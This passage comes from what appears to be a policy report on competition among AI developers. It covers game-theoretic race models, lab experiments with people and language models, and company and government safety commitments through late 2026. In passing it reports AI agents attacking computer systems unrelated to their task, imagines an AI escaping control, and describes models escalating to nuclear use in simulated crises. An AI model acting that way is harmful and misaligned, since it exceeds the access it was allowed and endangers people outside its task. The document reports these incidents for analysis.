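With four companies the figure is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. The bias towards release arises because a single mistake is enough to cause one, even though the individual estimates are not biased that way.

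The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If a pause were truly worth +1 but needed the consent of all five companies, the same errors would cause it to fail 58 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous consent therefore makes a bad pause unlikely but also blocks many good ones.

Rational actors can correct for the curse without talking to each other. A company's decision to release makes a difference only if all the others have decided against it, so it should ask what the release would be worth given that every other company had judged it harmful. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of initiatives vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. Someone deciding alone should then act on any positive estimate. If two people could act, each should do so only when their own estimate is above 0.54, and with four the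 threshold is about 1. This Bayesian calculation treats the other people's choices as evidence. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do it reliably, and suggest simpler rules, such as abiding by a majority vote.

One of their historical cases comes from the start of the nuclear arms race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Biologists did better in 1974, when a large group agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They resumed under common guidelines after a conference in 1975.

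Bostrom and colleagues accept that people who defied the majority have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did by leaking the Pentagon Papers, although such successes may be easier to remember than failures. Their model also differs from a race because an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, so nobody gains by being first. In a race, the two problems can reinforce each other. The least worried company takes the first step because it misjudges the danger, and the others match it for the reasons Birch did, even if they judge the danger correctly.

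### Small increments or honest disagreement

If the least worried company sets the pace, it may be hard to tell whether companies are trapped in a race or simply disagree about the risk. Matthew Barnett took the second view in the discussion of *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*. He started from economist Charles Jones's model, in which a society weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction. Extinction would kill the people who run AI companies along with everyone else, so they can't leave the harm to others as a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. Barnett argued that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would be widely shared too. A company weighing only its own interests would therefore already consider much of what matters to society. On this account, companies race because they disagree on factual questions about risk and growth, and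 the explanation is "epistemic, not game-theoretic".

One reply described how small increases in risk could still add up. The head of a company may think that an AI catastrophe would be just as fatal whoever caused it, and that rivals are at least as dangerous. Only the winner gets control over the technology, so a little more risk looks worthwhile for a better chance of winning. When several companies reason this way, each takes the risk added by the others as given when deciding whether to add more. Ordinary business pressure can have the same effect, since a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on sales while the leader earns large margins.

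The ladder shows that the second mechanism needs no disagreement at all, because Alder and Birch agree on every number and still climb to 75 per cent. It also shows when Barnett would be right. If a safe loss is worth L instead of 0.2, the first step gains

0.1175 − 0.15L

with the rival fixed. This is negative once L is above 0.78. If the loser of a safe race gets nearly four-fifths of what the winner gets, then even a company that ignores its rival's replies has no reason to take the first step. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much worse it is to lose. Barnett thinks that most executives want profit and market share, not dominance over their rivals. That lowers the stakes, but a company that expects bankruptcy if it comes second still has a low L.

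By the end of the exchange the two sides were closer than they first appeared. Barnett agreed that competition makes companies take somewhat more risk, but doubted that it makes AI development much faster than would be best for society. As a test, he proposed that companies that wanted collective restraint but felt forced to race would lobby for rules to slow everyone down, and he knew of no such lobbying in 2025. Some later evidence counts against his view. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Employees do not set company policy, and signing a letter takes little effort. But together with Amodei's and Hassabis's statements that they would prefer a pause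 if everyone joined it, the letter suggests that at least some people in the industry feel caught in a race they would rather slow.

### How much the contest might cost

The economist Li Gan has tried to measure the gap between racing and coordination in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out the value of all three.

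Delay reduces the danger by giving safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but increases it by prolonging exposure to dangerous systems. Gan measures both effects by cumulative hazard, H, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance. When every company spends half its computing power on capability, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083. Extra safety knowledge lowers it by about 0.11, and extra exposure raises it by about 0.03.

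A single company does not get this whole benefit from its own delay, because only a third of the hazard comes from its own AI. A month's delay also reduces its expected payoff by about 0.25 per cent through discounting and 2.5 per cent through a lower chance of winning the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if a third of the reduction in H exceeds 0.0275, so the full reduction must exceed about 0.083. If one rule bound all three companies, no company's chance of winning would fall and the full reduction would count. Delay would then be worthwhile whenever it lowered H by more than 0.0025 a month, which is one thirty-third of the threshold for a company acting alone.

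Two forces raise the bar. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each company ignores the two-thirds of the hazard reduction that comes from its rivals' delay under a common rule. Gan calls the second the hazard externality, and calculates what happens when one or both are removed:

| Conditions | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
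|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Under the common rule, capability research nearly stops, but computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. A less drastic rule allowing at most 12 months of delay would still lower the risk from 75 to 47 per cent. A common rule that also raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent. Without a limit on speed, the same increase in safety work lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent, partly because the companies respond by putting 75 per cent of their computing power into capability. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to safety audits but not to a speed limit, so in this model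 it leaves the incentive to race in place.

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on whether one removes it before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total improvement from removing both. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. A company that bears only a third of the hazard it creates needs only a third as much incentive to speed up, so the same prize has a much stronger effect.

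One company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This achieves 27 per cent of the improvement from binding all three to the same limit. A milder cut by one company achieves a similar fraction of what it would if all three made it. Near the starting point, rivals respond to a small cut by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what every survivor keeps, and by slowing down if the prize is large.

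The companies in this model choose their speeds once, so none can slow down during the race to keep a bargain going or speed up to punish a breach. Rivals slow down only because the restrained company threatens their chance of winning less. The 27 per cent therefore measures restraint without promises or threats. A pledge could do better if rivals expected to reciprocate, as with Alder's steps down the ladder, or worse if they exploited it.

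Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow companies to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its findings added, because those findings would advance everyone's AI at the same time. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Adding companies makes the race worse in the model. Two companies would put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability and face a 53 per cent risk, while four would put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk.

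### What the estimate assumes

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's proposals. The 50 per cent share is also an assumption, and Gan sets the contest's sensitivity to a head start so that racing companies settle on exactly that share. At that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as sensitive, companies would take 29 months and run a 49 per cent risk. If it were twice as sensitive, they would take under 15 months and run an 81 per cent risk. The model can show what follows if companies race this hard for these reasons, but it does not establish that they do.

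Delay helps because it gives safety research more time. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would only prolong exposure to danger, so a racing company would not slow down and a common rule would not require it. The calculation also leaves out any danger after takeoff ends, and the common rule maximizes the companies' expected value without including losses to the public. A rule that included those losses might be even stricter.

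When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement if done first, 20 per cent if done second, and 44 per cent on average. Gan finds that if the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no contest is needed to explain the assumed speed, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make companies use more than half their computing power for capability. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but these are for AI in general, not for a full-speed takeoff.

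This gives Barnett's explanation some support from a model built around racing. Companies that sincerely put the risk at 10 per cent would go this fast even with no prize for being first. But that would still be faster than was best for them as a group, because each would ignore most of the danger it created for the others. In Gan's equations, the benefit of a month's delay at this speed is proportional to H, so the companies would jointly choose this speed only if they put the risk at about 4 per cent or less.

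## Experiments with people and language models

Experiments can show whether real players foresee each other's replies, as whole-game analysis assumes, or judge one step at a time.

Economists have studied contests in the laboratory since the 1980s. In 2002, for example, Zizzo ran a patent race in which progress was uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han review this work in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They note that people often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the effect varies with the rules and with who is ahead. These experiments rarely let players move faster by accepting a danger that builds up over the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed one that does.

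### A race for two pounds

Each participant represents a company and races online against a stranger. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. If both choose safe development, they earn 1 point each, and if both choose unsafe development, they earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them equally.

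The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner that played unsafe in six out of nine rounds would face a 60 per cent risk. The loser faces no risk and keeps its earnings from the rounds.

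In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected people's general taste for risk to affect how often they played unsafe. The data, 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards, supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels. Before the race they had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and their pick did not predict how often they played unsafe.

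The researchers added the 10 per cent level after seeing the first results. Participants at that level played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the higher levels is barely statistically significant in a conventional test, and it is not significant in regressions that follow each player from round to round.

Simple strategies show how surprising the lack of a difference between 60 and 90 per cent is. If players are either always safe or always unsafe, they earn these average amounts over the whole race:

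| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once the maximum risk reaches 51.5 per cent, and mutual unsafe play remains one up to 92.1 per cent. Between those levels the players are in an assurance game, and they need less trust in each other to play safe as the maximum risk rises. At 60 per cent, a player choosing between these two strategies should play safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too, while at 90 per cent being 3 per cent sure is enough.

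Participants could also react during the race, which makes constant safety easy to exploit. Against a player who is always safe, a rival who plays unsafe once and safe from then on wins the whole prize by half a step, with a setback risk of only about 10 per cent even at the highest risk level. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, both players play unsafe throughout in every equilibrium at the 10 and 60 per cent risk levels. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy. In an evolutionary version of the game, reconstructed for *Humans Are More Diverse*, unsafe play falls from 98 per cent at the 60 per cent risk level to 2 per cent at the 90 per cent level, though the same model can fit the participants' choices if it includes much more random behaviour.

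Participants may have judged one move at a time. In a nine-round race, each unsafe choice adds about 7 percentage points of risk under the 60 per cent maximum and 10 points under the 90 per cent maximum. That difference is easy to overlook when the same choice brings more income and progress. The stakes were also small, since a setback cost a few pounds at most and participants kept a separate £2 fee. People who could lose their company or their lives might consider the level of risk much more carefully.

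### Copying the rival

The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns, and these findings are exploratory. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice (the chance of choosing unsafe divided by the chance of choosing safe) were 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after the rival had played safe. A participant with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe after the rival played safe would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival played unsafe.

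The size of the effect depends on the analysis. If the analysis lets the effect vary with the participant's own last move, the odds are 1.8 times as high for people who had just played safe and 2.7 times as high for people who had just played unsafe. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the 1.8 falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. That test may be too strict, because the experiment paired strangers at random, so a pair's shared level of unsafe play could itself come from the players copying each other.

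Participants were more likely to play safe after their rival did, so copying can spread restraint as well as risk. This gives some support to the idea behind pacing, that a company can slow down and expect a rival to follow. But participants could see each other's moves after every round, and AI companies usually can't.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent, so each step behind raised them by about 34 per cent. The result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. The effect of a lead is also hard to separate from the effect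 of habit, because unsafe moves are faster and people who favour them get ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

Participants who opened with an unsafe move had 1.3 times the odds of playing unsafe afterwards. The odds ratio falls to about 1.2 and is no longer clearly significant when the analysis includes recent moves and race position.

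Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Unsafe moves also endangered only the player who made them, unlike in models with a shared catastrophe. A rival's haste therefore threatened only a player's chance of winning, and a player who lost the race couldn't suffer a setback. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be closer to the danger that worries AI researchers. People might copy unsafe moves more or less in such a game.

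### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, who include both designers of the original experiment, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. For each group of players, they also fitted a statistical model that predicted a player's next choice from five facts, including the maximum risk, the race position and the rival's last move. The table's last column gives the share of these predictions that rested on the rival's last move.

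| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its rival's last move barely helped predict its next one. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe less than half as often as people, yet its choices depended on the rival's last move about as much as theirs did. A player's average rate of unsafe play is therefore a poor guide to whether it would escalate in response to a rival. Claude Opus 5's average of 33 per cent is especially misleading, because the model almost always played unsafe at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest. That pattern is much closer to what the theory predicts than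 anything the human participants did.

People also differed more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while two patterns covered nearly all the races of the two Claude models. A simulated industry in which one language model plays every company would probably understate how differently real companies behave.

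A language model can make plausible moves without understanding the game. To test understanding directly, Pham and colleagues put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may do much better, but the researchers did not test them this way.

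The wording of the game changed how Qwen2.5-7B played, even when the rules stayed the same. It never played unsafe when the researchers told it the race was about technology, but it played unsafe up to a third of the time when they used other stories. In another version, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story then affected the model's moves only when P meant safe, not when Q did. The model also failed a comprehension test on this version, so its moves are poor evidence of how it weighs risk.

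The larger models also responded to instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk instead of avoiding it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for risk made no difference. The two results are not really comparable, because the experimenter gave the model its attitude and repeated it throughout the race, whereas the human participants brought their own.

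Pham and colleagues also tested races with more players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results do not contradict the theories in which extra competitors add risk.

### One decision, many kinds of game

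Cobben and colleagues cover far more situations but allow only one decision in each. Their 1,535 scenarios include rival militaries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, and a language model recommends an action to each side. Across 15 models, the recommendations led to the socially best outcome in 77 per cent of chicken games, 57 per cent of stag hunts and 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

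Several language models cooperated more often in prisoner's dilemmas than in stag hunts, the opposite of what one would expect from the payoffs alone, since cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 70 per cent of stag hunts, and GPT-5.2 in 59 and 31 per cent. The moral tone of the stories used to present the games may have influenced the models more than the incentives did. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Results from bare payoff tables could therefore be a poor guide to the advice the same system would give a defence minister.

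The researchers also changed the scenarios to make cooperation easier. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Commitments were less reliable. In chicken, binding agreements raised the share of games in which neither side yielded from 6 to 38 per cent, and non-binding messages raised it to 26 per cent. Each side often pressed ahead after learning that the other would yield. The result resembles Schelling's bargainers whose final offers cross in the post, except that here each side relied on the other's promise to give way.

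### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how escalation develops over several moves, using 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

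No language model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than they secured compliance. But rivals might have kept escalating without a threat, so the 25 per cent figure alone does not show that threats made matters worse. The scoring may also have discouraged compromise, because if neither side won outright, the final balance between them decided the winner.

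Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour substantially. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strikes on the enemy's homeland. In one game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last. The simulation included random accidents to imitate miscommunication, and one of these turned the campaign into all-out war. The last-turn attack fits the backward-induction argument about races with a known end. However, the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

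Payne also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could come from the language model, the scenario or chance.

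Few researchers who simulate social behaviour with language models check whether a result holds when the wording or design changes, according to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues did so for nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They asked eight language models to advise governments in 151 situations, putting each question five times and shuffling the possible answers each time. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A single run of a long simulated crisis, in which each choice affects the next, could therefore easily have ended differently.

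The advice was also much less warlike than the conduct in Payne's simulations. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent, and no language model recommended use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. In Payne's simulations, each of the three models used nuclear weapons in at least 64 per cent of its games. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models does not fully explain the gap. A game of many turns gives a model more chances to choose nuclear use than a single question does, and it includes an opponent who may use nuclear weapons first.

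Seven of the eight language models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the question added that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues point out that giving different countries different advice may be strategically appropriate, and their test has no correct answers to judge the advice against.

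A language model playing a president loses nothing if its imaginary country is destroyed, and it answers to no voters, generals or shareholders. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) defends experiments with language models as a way to see whether a theoretical mechanism produces coherent behaviour in an artificial setting, but not as a replacement for experiments with people or historical research. The experiments are more directly relevant to governments that use language models as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues warn that language models could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

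## What developers and governments have committed to

Payoffs determine what a promise is worth in a model, but the worth of a real promise depends heavily on whom it binds, under what conditions, whether rivals can tell if it is being kept, and what the promisor would lose by breaking it. Most promises that AI developers and governments made between 2023 and early December 2026 are weakest on the last two points.

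| Commitment | Who is bound | Condition | What rivals can observe | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a joint pause, January 2026 | Nobody | Every competitor pauses | The statement | Embarrassment |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | Some loosen if rivals are less careful | The published text | Reputation, and fines in California |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | None | What the evaluators publish | Reputation |
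| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | None | Little, unless evaluators confirm it | Reputation |
| White House accord | Six American companies | None | What the audits disclose | No penalty |
| US-China incident channel | Two governments | None | Whether the other side reports | No stated penalty |

### Restraint that depends on rivals

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did, but neither took on an obligation. The condition is also hard to meet. If a company has five rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining a pause, the chance that all five join is only about 33 per cent. An executive who never wanted a pause could therefore make the same statement with little risk of having to act on it. Even in the assurance game, a company that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it too gains by talking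 about restraint.

In a written safety framework, a company says in advance what it will do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. But some frameworks let a company relax its commitments if rivals are less careful. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

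OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to loosen its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Two companies that both followed this rule could not start a cycle of loosening, since each could loosen its safeguards only in response to a less careful company. A third company that ignored the rule could lead both to loosen theirs, much as the most optimistic actor decides for everyone in the unilateralist's curse.

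Anthropic has moved from an unconditional promise towards a conditional one. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in version 3, in February 2026, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that month that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits the models in which the leader is far enough ahead to slow down. However, Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and a rival can't check that judgement.

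California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise but not for openly withdrawing it. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, bad publicity from a violation probably matters more than the fine.

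### Anthropic's proposals and its own obligations

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. His plan has three steps:

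1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step was a commitment, and it bound only Anthropic. The other two were proposals that needed rivals or governments to act.

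Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported publicly that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Rivals thus learned about internal progress at Anthropic that they could not have observed themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of disclosure makes pacing easier.

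A company can send away evaluators it has invited. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks voluntary oversight looks more like Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before its collapse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, he expects the money to come from people with a stake in the company.

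In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing in general. Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so he was asking for less than the joint pause he had discussed in January.

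The same essay announced two voluntary steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals.

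The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he notes that Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and supposes that six more generations of models might lead to a dangerous level of capability. Six such waits would total 84 days.

The actual delay would be shorter than the 14-day wait, because Anthropic can keep using its older models in the meantime. Suppose the older models double the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed. In 14 days with the older models, researchers would do as much work as they could in 12.7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by only 1.3 days. If the new model would raise the speed to four times the unaided speed, the delay would be seven days. The rule thus has the most effect when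 each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when a speed limit is most needed, but even then it delays each generation by only about a week.

Postponing pre-training is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. As a signal, the delay has the same weakness as Birch's postponed product. Rivals can't easily tell when training would otherwise have begun, and some of the security work would have been worth doing anyway. In Patell and Guest's terms, the delay is a sunk cost because it adds no penalty for racing later.

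Amodei also expects rivals to copy good practices without any agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This resembles the imitation in Han and colleagues' models, with the payoff coming from job applicants. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. It also considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate.

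### The White House accord

According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably within days of the September essay. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

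The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no speed limit, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

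In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model of voluntary pledges, pledges work because developers who break them face a sanction. The accord has audits, which could help to detect a breach, but nothing that would slow a company down afterwards. The companies also made no promise about how fast they would develop AI, so an auditor could find all of a company's controls in order even if the company was racing as fast as it could.

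Altman also promised the same day that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private could make restraint easier, because a private company has fewer shareholders pressing it to release products. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would expect a return too.

### The United States and China

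Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

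Neither the U.S. nor China promised to slow down AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel between the two governments, or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. According to the account Bessent gave afterwards, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent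 says* (2026), the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. That account does not establish whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue.

The channel addresses one of Fearon's two causes of war, the information that states hide from each other. If a Chinese AI escaped control and attacked American networks, a quick warning could stop Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. Beijing might still keep quiet to avoid revealing how capable or how badly secured its systems were. The channel does not address the other cause, the inability to commit. The military agreement is a promise about conduct, but a rival can hardly verify that the promise is kept, because the rival would see an attack but not who had approved it.

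Both governments went on competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Amodei also wants to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China. His approach nearly reverses Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares technology to give the laggard a reason not to race. Keeping the controls could preserve a lead that gives American companies time for safety work, but it offers China little in return for holding back.

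### What the companies did next

Few of these promises had been seriously tested by early December, and companies make many important decisions in private. As Basu notes, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those decisions did not break the accord because they came before it, but rivals could not easily detect a similar decision made afterward.

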